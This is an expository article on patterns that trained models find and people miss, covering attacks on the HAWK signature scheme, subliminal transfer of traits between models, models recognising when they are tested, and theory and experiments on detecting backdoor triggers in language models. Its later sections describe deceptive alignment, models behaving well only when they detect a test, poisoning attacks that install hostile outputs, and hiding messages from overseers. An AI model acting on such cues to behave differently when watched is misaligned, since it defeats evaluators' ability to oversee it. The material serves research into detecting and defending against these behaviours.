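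CIRG recommends continuing to adopt the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and expects researchers to improve the attack soon. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) also sees no reason for users to change anything immediately, but says the standards' key strengths need reassessment. According to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai, Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

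By contrast, Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for their security. It also asks AI companies to publish which attacks they tried and how much effort they spent, since a failed search means little without those details.

The unstructured case matters most for planted problems, because the hardness proofs for periodic neurons and Gaussian pancakes start from general lattices. The new attack therefore doesn't affect those proofs. Anthropic also found no better classical attack on structured systems. CIRG mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the ETH, but describes them as only slightly faster than exponential.

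### The attack on HAWK

An attack from July 2026 targets HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that relies on the difficulty of recognizing a simple lattice in disguise. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in NIST's competition for new signature standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which is much better than earlier ones, in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

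The model found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. The new attack halves the effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but HAWK would lose much of its efficiency advantage.

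The cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than human experts had. Green also argues that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. The same concern applies to many planted problems, which have attracted fewer specialists than encryption standards have.

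HAWK had much less theoretical support than plain LWE, and researchers had been trying to break it for a much shorter time. The successful attack is a reason to distrust new hardness assumptions with special structure, but less of a reason to distrust old ones without it.

### Discovery by training and discovery by a trained model

In the experiments on parities, single-index models and graphs, networks had to find the hidden pattern during training. By contrast, the model that broke HAWK had already finished its general training. It read published papers, reasoned in text, exchanged messages with other copies of itself, and ran calculations in Python and the mathematics program Sage. Anthropic describes no further training on the problem. The 2026 results on 3-SAT and lattices also came from trained models searching for algorithms, rather than from networks trained on examples of hidden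 patterns.

For noiseless parity with 25 secret bits out of 50, online SGD would need around 6 × 10⁴⁰ steps at the conjectured rate. A trained model that can run code could find the secret bits in a fraction of a second with Gaussian elimination, if it tested for a parity. Statistical query bounds therefore don't limit what a model can find with tools.

A true computational threshold limits the algorithms that training can find as well as those that people can design. No known program can recover a 500-bit secret in a practical amount of time when a tenth of the labels are wrong. A trained model could do so only by finding a better algorithm, which would refute or weaken the hardness conjecture.

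To discover hidden structure, a trained model also needs access to the relevant data, something to prompt a search, and enough computation. During ordinary training, a faint correlation may be spread over millions of documents, while a model answering a question sees only what is in its context or what its tools can retrieve. In Anthropic's companion project on a weakened version of the AES cipher, the model at first wrote that there was nothing easy to find, and made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. The HAWK attack took many hours of written reasoning and experiments, far more computation than a network can do in a single pass from input to output.

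The two kinds of discovery can overlap during reinforcement learning. If a model works out a rule in its written reasoning and is rewarded for the result, later updates may build that rule into the weights, even if gradient descent would not have found it from the labels alone. Whether this happens depends on the information and actions available to the model during training, so a bound for SGD on random examples cannot rule it out.

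## Correlations that language models pick up and people miss

A planted problem comes with an exact description of how the data were generated, so researchers can calculate how much signal the data contain and compare it with how much known algorithms need. Photographs and ordinary text have no such description, and nobody knows either amount for them. Researchers have still found several cases where a model picked up a pattern that people had overlooked, but such patterns may be easy for an algorithm to find.

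### Predictive patterns in images

Image classifiers provided an early example. A classifier can label a photograph of a dog as a cat after a change too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced such errors to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well in real data, although people cannot make sense of them and tiny changes to the image can destroy them.

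Their main evidence came from training new classifiers on altered images with labels that looked wrong. A picture that still looked like a dog had the label "cat" because the alteration had made an earlier classifier classify it as a cat. Classifiers trained only on such images did well on new, unaltered photographs, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are also in photographs of real cats. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images, the resulting classifiers were harder to fool but less accurate.

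The explanation is incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some altered images exploit flaws in one particular network, not patterns in the data. People can also perceive the alterations to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people had to guess which label a machine had assigned, and did better than chance on most of the images.

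People can miss a pattern simply because it is spread thinly over many inputs. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with independent random brightness, and each pixel's average differs from its normal value by 0.02 standard deviations, in one direction for cats and in the opposite direction for dogs. No person would see this. A computer can multiply each pixel by the label (+1 or −1) and average the results over 2,500 images, which takes only 25 million multiplications. A classifier that uses these averages as weights labels new images correctly about 92% of the time. Every pixel carries a little of the signal, so the learner doesn't have to find several pixels together, as it does with a parity. Ordinary training found the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, so those patterns cannot have been computationally hard to find either.

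### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is a more surprising case, because the data seem to have nothing to do with what the model learns from them. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced it in 2025. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it produce unrelated data. A second model, the student, acquired the trait by training on these data. Their main experiments used lists of numbers, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that they also used code and written reasoning.

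Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. With wolves as the favourite animal, it works like this:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to love wolves. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
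3. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about wolves. It trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

Before this training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it mentioned them in 50.4% with its default system prompt, and in 97.9% when both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues also trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, which rules out training on numbers being enough by itself to cause the increase.

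Cloud and colleagues inspected the numbers by hand, asked a language model to classify them and placed many examples in a model's context, but none of these methods reliably detected the trait. The effect also appears in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, acquired preferences from a teacher's paraphrases of unrelated text. The data had passed two automated judges and a keyword filter, and the researchers had checked flagged samples by hand. Transmission was strong for only two of the five traits, weak for two others and not significant for the fifth. The checks may also have missed slight differences in meaning between the teacher's paraphrases and neutral ones.

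### The shared starting weights act as a key

Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same base model.

A hypothetical example shows how a shared origin helps. Suppose the instruction to love wolves makes the teacher choose one number 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. Among 100,000 numbers, it then appears about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a difference of about six standard deviations. Anyone who knew the usual frequency could detect this by counting. Someone with only the lists can see that the number is slightly common, but doesn't know whether that is unusual for this model, let alone how it relates to wolves.

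The student's starting weights contain the missing information. When a model trains to predict the next symbol, the gradient for each possible symbol depends on the difference between the symbol's frequency in the data and the probability the model already gives it. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, whatever they share cancels out and mainly the effect of the trait remains. The difference also includes all the unrelated ways the two models choose numbers if the student starts from another base model.

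Training on the numbers must also change the weights in a way that raises the preference for the animal. For example, a network might have two weights, w₁ and w₂, with an output on numbers of w₁ + w₂ and a preference for wolves of w₁. The teacher acquires its trait when w₁ increases by 0.1, which also raises its output on numbers by 0.1. A student that starts with the teacher's original weights is then trained to match the new output. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent increases each by 0.05. The student's output on numbers now matches the teacher's, and its preference for wolves has risen by 0.05, although it never trained on anything about wolves. In a different network, where the preference for wolves is w₂ − w₁, the same training would leave the preference unchanged because both weights rise by the same amount.

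Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step of size ε in the direction g, which reduces some loss L that measures the trait. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on the student's training inputs change with each weight. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about εJg. If the student then takes one small step with learning rate η to match them under squared loss, its weights move by ηεJᵀJg. Since g points against the gradient of L, the resulting change in L is about

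$$-\,\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jg\rVert^2 .$$

This is never positive, so to a first approximation the student's step cannot move the student away from the trait, whatever inputs it trains on. The student moves towards the trait unless the teacher's step had no effect on the outputs for those inputs. The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it covers only one small step by the teacher and one by the student, whereas most experiments use a teacher with a system prompt and train the student for many steps.

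Subliminal learning therefore doesn't challenge any hardness conjecture. Those conjectures concern a learner that receives only the data, while the student also has the teacher's starting weights. These weights act like the key to a cipher, and reading a message with the key doesn't show that the cipher is weak. Abbe and Sandon's starting weights contained a general learning algorithm, but the student's contain information about this particular teacher. To bear on the conjectures, a result would need a student with unrelated starting weights and a hidden pattern that researchers had independent reasons to believe was hard to find.

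Researchers who have access to the models can locate much of the signal. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to the positions where the teacher would choose a different symbol than the same model would without the trait. When the student's training skipped those positions, the effect disappeared.

### A fragile effect that travels by several routes

Small changes can remove the effect. Nief and colleagues trained student models with one system prompt and tested them with another. The table gives the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves for each combination of prompts. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

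| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers with "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | none | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | none | 13.3% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |

The system prompt works somewhat like a trigger here, although nobody intended to install one. When Nief and colleagues switched off the learned changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, most of the preference disappeared.

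Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was weak or absent when this set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which puts no lower limit on the effect over a long training run. But Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and the conclusion may not apply to those because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, showed no effect.

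Other studies have found that a trait can reach the student even when the teacher writes none of the training text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that scores existing data by how well they agree with a teacher that has the trait, then trains the student on the data selected this way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains on its own answers, and a judge with a hidden trait gives each answer a single score. The part of the score that reflects qualities any judge would reward is 10 to 100 times as large as the part due to the trait. The trait can reach the student only through how the judge ranks the student's answers to the same question, yet the experiments show that it sometimes does.

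A trait can also pass from the first student to later ones. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained chains of models in which each student became the next teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly over the later ones. Still, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists two studies from the same year that found the effect brittle. Researchers also disagree about its mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, attributes the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity that the student learns to reproduce.

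The experiments show that training can exploit weak correlations that filters and human reviewers miss. A company that trains a new model on the filtered output of an older, related model cannot assume that the filter has removed every unwanted trait.

### How well models recognise tests

Developers test models before release, and a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. Models may recognise tests by patterns that nobody meant to include.

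Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, asking nine leading models to judge whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Needham and colleagues' simple human baseline was 0.92 overall, so people spotted tests better than the best model in that comparison.

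Li and colleagues built an updated benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models they tested scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.89 corresponds to about 81% correct answers. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones. Asking every model identically worded questions, as Needham and colleagues had done, lowered some scores by up to 0.08 compared with choosing the questions for each model. The benchmark has no human score, so it can't show whether models have overtaken people.

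### Obvious cues and subtle ones

Some cues that a model is being tested are easy for anyone to see. While searching a long document for a planted sentence in 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that the sentence might be there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Later tests have other cues, such as tasks that cannot be completed, tools that make misbehaviour convenient, and simulated computers that return implausible results.

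Formulaic wording is less obvious. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), human annotators compared real requests with ones written by a language model and ones made from a template. They picked the real request as most likely to come from a person 39.2% of the time, the model-written one 36.1% and the templated one 24.7%. So people could barely tell real requests from model-written ones, but they noticed something odd about the templated ones. Language models spotted the templated requests more easily than people did, but they were not generally better at recognising real ones. When the requests shared opinions, the models rated model-written ones as more realistic than real ones.

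The most subtle cue that Li and colleagues found was the writing style of the AI in the transcript. They had six models rate how much transcripts resembled real use. All the transcripts came from real use, and the same six models had produced them. Every judge rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, by an average margin of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings, and most of this was due to style rather than to differences in what users had asked for. The effect remained when they replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation with another model's text.

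Style can make a model look better or worse at recognising tests than it is. If a benchmark takes its test transcripts from one model and its real ones from another, a judge can score well just by telling the two writers apart. Li and colleagues showed that the mix of writers can even change which model ranks highest. The builders of earlier collections had not controlled for this correlation, but it is not computationally hard to find.

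### What models write about being tested

In system cards, the documents that report tests of a new model, developers mostly count how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes replaying 54,218 tasks from its employees' real use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra wrote the final turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real conversation from a pair containing one real conversation and one of Astra's simulated ones,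 it was right only 57.4% of the time.

Models mentioned being evaluated much more often in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest level. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. In a test that used a deliberately vulnerable server as bait, Astra reasoned mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in a simulation.

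OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and infers that later versions will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes its approach.

These rates don't measure accuracy. A model that mentioned testing in every conversation would score 100% even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down. Li and colleagues cite work in which models without written reasoning mentioned testing less than 1% of the time, but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware. Other researchers used a simple linear formula to distinguish tests from real use based on the internal activity of Llama 3.3.

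### Matching the tasks

Researchers can find out which cues matter by comparing tests and real use on the same tasks. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, then ran the same tasks in a simulation that closely imitated the real software. When models were shown one real and one simulated transcript, most did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

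Even in the improved environment, the same models readily recognised tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, because of the nature of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues point out that cues from the task may be unavoidable, because tests often concern high-stakes situations where models aren't yet used. A model that grew suspicious of such a task in a test would probably be just as suspicious of it in real use, so the test could still predict its behaviour there.

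A smaller experiment on a later model had a similar result. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a human annotator rated from 0 to 1 how aware Claude Opus 4.8 seemed of being tested. The ratings averaged 0.53 for 16 transcripts from standard tests and 0.20 for nine from more realistic tests.

Copying the tasks and the software reduced the models' performance to near chance, which suggests that they mostly use cues that test designers can find and remove, rather than a statistical trace that every simulation leaves. More capable models may detect differences that these experiments missed. But nobody has proposed a reason why any of the known cues should be computationally hard to find, so recognising them is not evidence that training can cross a computational threshold.

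## Hidden triggers: what training can install, a defender can learn

A hidden trigger is an input condition under which a model switches to a different, hidden behaviour. Models already recognise many tests, and a model that behaved well only when it recognised one would have such a trigger. Attackers can also install triggers, and security researchers call the result a backdoor. An attacker's trigger is easy to define mathematically, so theorists use backdoors to study deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently once it judges that training is over.

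### An attacker as a stand-in for training

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a model with a backdoor. The clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger, and a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original model before the attack. In both cases, the deceptive or backdoored model behaves almost identically to its counterpart on ordinary inputs and very differently on a few rare ones, so ordinary testing is unlikely to tell them apart.

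The analogy is imperfect because ordinary training, not an adversary, would produce a deceptively aligned model, so treating training as an attacker is a worst-case assumption. The trigger would also come from the model's own reasoning about whether it was still in training. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, points out that such a model could wait for a cue that testers cannot include in their tests. A defence that works against randomly chosen triggers may not work against a trigger like that.

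### The detection game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem into a game between an attacker and a defender. The players use functions that return 0 or 1, which could represent one bit of a model's output.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
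3. The attacker chooses an altered function f*. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of random inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on additional random inputs. The defender has to judge one particular input while the model is in use, which is easier than judging the model as a whole. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who deliberately builds a trigger can make it undetectable to any efficient inspection of the model alone.

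It is essential that the attacker chooses f before learning the trigger. Suppose that every available function outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, f could output 1 on the trigger and the altered function f* could output 1 somewhere else. The defender would then always see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an input on which that function outputs 0, and could only guess. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. f* must then output 1 there, so the defender can flag any input that gets a 1.

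### How small a change the defender can catch

The outcome depends on how flexible the available functions are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that output 1 for numbers above some cutoff and 0 for the rest have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single number either answer but can't give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. ARC describes a neural network's VC dimension as similar to its number of weights.

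Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, but not if ε is larger. The defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, which is 98.5% when d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. If ε is instead one in a thousand, the best attacker holds every defender to about 50%. This attacker uses a set of inputs on which every combination of answers is possible. Changing one answer then produces another ordinary function, so the defender can't detect the change from the other answers.

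The winning defence is to learn what the original function would have answered:

1. Collect the suspect function's answers on a sample of random inputs.
2. Learn a new function from these examples, and use it to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples, and flag the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function.

Learning from another model's answers is known as distillation, so ARC calls this method "distillation plus ensembling". Each sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it usually misses the inputs where f* differs from f. In the example where ε is one in a million, a sample has about 200,000 inputs. At most one sample in five then contains an altered answer, and predictions from the other samples are wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average, so the majority vote outweighs the contaminated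 samples.

The 0.5% figure is an average over random inputs, and it applies to the trigger only because the trigger was chosen at random. A trigger that a model computed itself might be the kind of input on which the newly learned functions also go wrong.

ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough in deceptive alignment, because if the model misbehaved more often, training would encounter the bad behaviour and remove it. But ARC doubts that the defence would work there, since a newly learned model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Christiano and colleagues also analysed a defence that averages the answers of many functions close to the suspect one, without learning a new function. It does almost as well in the game. ARC similarly worries that a deceptive strategy might be simple and general enough to survive this averaging.

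### When the defender has to be fast

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class of functions, the defender can use it instead, and the whole defence becomes fast.

Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random and that every tree has at most 1,000 end points. A random input then has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more checks. If an altered tree differs from the original on the trigger, it also differs on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits either tree checks when given the trigger. For the trees to differ on no more than one input in a trillion, they must make at least 40 checks on the trigger between them. The original tree almost certainly makes fewer than 20, so the altered tree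 has to make more than 20, and the defender can detect the trigger just by counting checks.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. They consider such defences more promising for deceptive alignment, where the defender might spot the step in which a model infers that training is over. But they know of few examples, and a decision tree is much easier to read than a neural network.

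Under two cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing against the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute essentially anything that neural networks of similar size can. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The original and altered functions in the proof differ on a single input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Detecting a trigger can therefore be possible with unlimited time but infeasible in polynomial time, as with planted problems.

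### Installing a rule means learning it

In the game, the attacker may write f* directly. Most published attacks on language models instead add poisoned examples to the training data, and gradient descent installs the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether a trigger installed this way could be as hard to recover as a cryptographic key. Recovering the trigger here means recovering the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule covers a huge number of inputs, blocking the triggers already seen does little good, because the attacker can always produce new ones.

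Kaneko's central lemma is short. Let S be a set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, let Train(S) be the model that results from training on them, and let B(M, x) equal 1 if model M shows the hidden behaviour on input x. Now consider

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x).$$

This procedure takes labelled examples and predicts whether a new input is a trigger, so it is a learning algorithm for the rule. It makes the same mistakes as the installed backdoor. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and activates on 3% of other inputs, the learner is wrong at most 5% of the time.

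Poisoned labels cannot install a rule that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, because a successful attack would be such an algorithm. If they can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the same training and recover it equally well. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with full access can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

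A rule that is easy to learn may still be impossible to install by ordinary training. For example, Gaussian elimination quickly solves noiseless parity with many secret bits, but SGD is not expected to. A defender who isn't restricted to gradient descent may therefore be able to learn rules that the attacker's training cannot.

### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The models learned to respond to triggers with a fixed hostile sentence, and nine tenths of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions. Both rules depended on a secret:

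- Under the learnable rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512.
- Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret random weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Recovering the weights is a relative of learning with errors (LWE).

The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equal number of labelled examples to answer yes or no. The table shows the accuracy of both sides on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that produced the hostile sentence and the share of other inputs that did not. Guessing gives 50%.

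| Model | Learnable rule: installed | Learnable rule: reconstructed | Hard rule: installed | Hard rule: reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the learnable rule, the attacker and defender both started at chance with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers increased. At 1,000 triggers, Qwen reached 79% for the attacker and 76% for the defender. With the hard rule, neither improved at any number of triggers. Llama produced the hostile sentence on 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs, so it showed no sign of distinguishing between them.

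When trained on the hard rule, the models separated the triggers in their training data from the non-triggers with 82% to 87% accuracy, so they had memorised many of the examples without finding the rule behind them. The lemma concerns rules that work on new inputs, so it doesn't rule out hidden behaviour on inputs that a model has memorised.

Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning could not find the hard rule, but it does not show that every fast algorithm would fail. The secret weights contain only 160 bits, so a few hundred labelled examples should in principle be enough to identify them. As with parity, training is limited by computation rather than data.

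Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice. On average, the attacker's accuracy was 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for word choice, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. Designing these triggers to evade particular detectors did not make them harder to learn from labelled examples.

### The defender needs examples of the trigger

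The theorem's weakest assumption for practical use is that the defender has a representative set of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigations after an incident. An attacker can make these examples hard to collect by choosing a rare trigger. The theorem shows only that once the defender has enough examples, learning the rule is no harder than installing it was.

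Reconstructing a rule is also different from detecting that a model has one, finding a single trigger or removing the hidden behaviour. It gives the defender a classifier but no explanation. In a sense, the compromised model is already such a classifier, because anyone who knows what the hidden behaviour looks like can run an input and check for it. The more informative half of the result is therefore that poisoned labels cannot install a rule that is hard to learn.

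Even that half covers only information that reaches the model through labels. The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution on which the trigger will later be tested. It does not cover inputs tailored to the rule, tampering with the randomness of training, direct changes to the weights, or outside services that the model consults. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these channels.

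In one experiment, the defender had to find its own examples. Each rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers in the compromised model, then labeled them using the model's responses. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search was also given the exact hidden response, which a real defender might not have.

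Other methods look for triggers without that knowledge. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to repeat parts of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed hidden responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It is less reliable when the hidden behaviour varies. A deceptively aligned model might have no poisoned examples to recover.

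*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses an approach closer to distillation. The method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models disagree. One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On one measure of disagreement, prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that almost matched the trigger scored 3.7. The gap was much smaller for a trigger that combined two conditions, with scores of 7.0 and 3.7.

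Near misses can lead a defender to an unknown trigger. However, Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers in their test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method also depends on the hidden computation being mostly inactive on ordinary prompts. A deceptive model might not meet that condition if it considered on every prompt whether it was still in training, because the clean model could learn to reproduce that reasoning too.

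### Obfuscation without cryptography

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the carefully scrambled programs that the impossibility theorem relies on. ARC accepts this but replies that a trained network could easily be obfuscated in a looser sense. Researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside large networks, even though nobody designed them to be unreadable, and a trigger could be hidden in the same way.

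This reply gives a reason to worry, but it doesn't extend the theorem. People find networks hard to read, but that is not evidence that no fast algorithm could read them, and better tools may make them easier to read. Kaneko's lemma doesn't remove the worry, because it shows that a defender can learn an installed rule from labelled triggers, and ARC is concerned about a defender who has the weights but no triggers.

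Such a defender may still have a record of how the model was trained. The impossible case in the game becomes easy if the defender knows the attacker's secret key. ARC compares knowing the key to watching a model's training instead of examining only the finished model. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the same work, Hilton recommends studying the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

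Watching training has since become part of ARC's main plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim of identifying each new structure as training adds it to the weights, then using that information to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically, even if no test has produced such behaviour. The post says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. ARC has mostly paused its work on recognising when a model produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, which could catch a trigger as it takes effect.

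## Safety arguments that rely on hidden structure staying hidden

The hardness conjectures suggest an argument that a model cannot misbehave covertly. It has three premises:

1. To misbehave without its overseer noticing, a model needs a signal in its inputs that it can read and the overseer cannot.
2. Such a signal is a planted pattern in the gap between the information threshold and the computational threshold.
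3. Training does not find patterns in the gap.

If all three hold, the model has no signal it can use. No published work appears to make this argument in full. The closest is AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*, which discusses the related question of whether models could hide messages in their own text. AISI notes that the strongest hiding methods usually need much longer chains of dependent steps than a language model carries out in a single pass. AISI therefore considers it unclear "whether a network could learn such circuits" and whether gradient descent would favour them. It lists this as an open problem and doesn't present it as a reason for confidence.

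### Testing the premises

The claim that training cannot find patterns in the gap is the best supported of the three. Efficient training is a fast algorithm, so it cannot succeed below a true computational threshold, and no experiment has shown it succeeding below a conjectured one.

Many published limits apply only to some algorithms. Networks that reuse data have learned single-index models from fewer samples than the limit for correlational queries allows, so a safety argument based on that limit would have failed.

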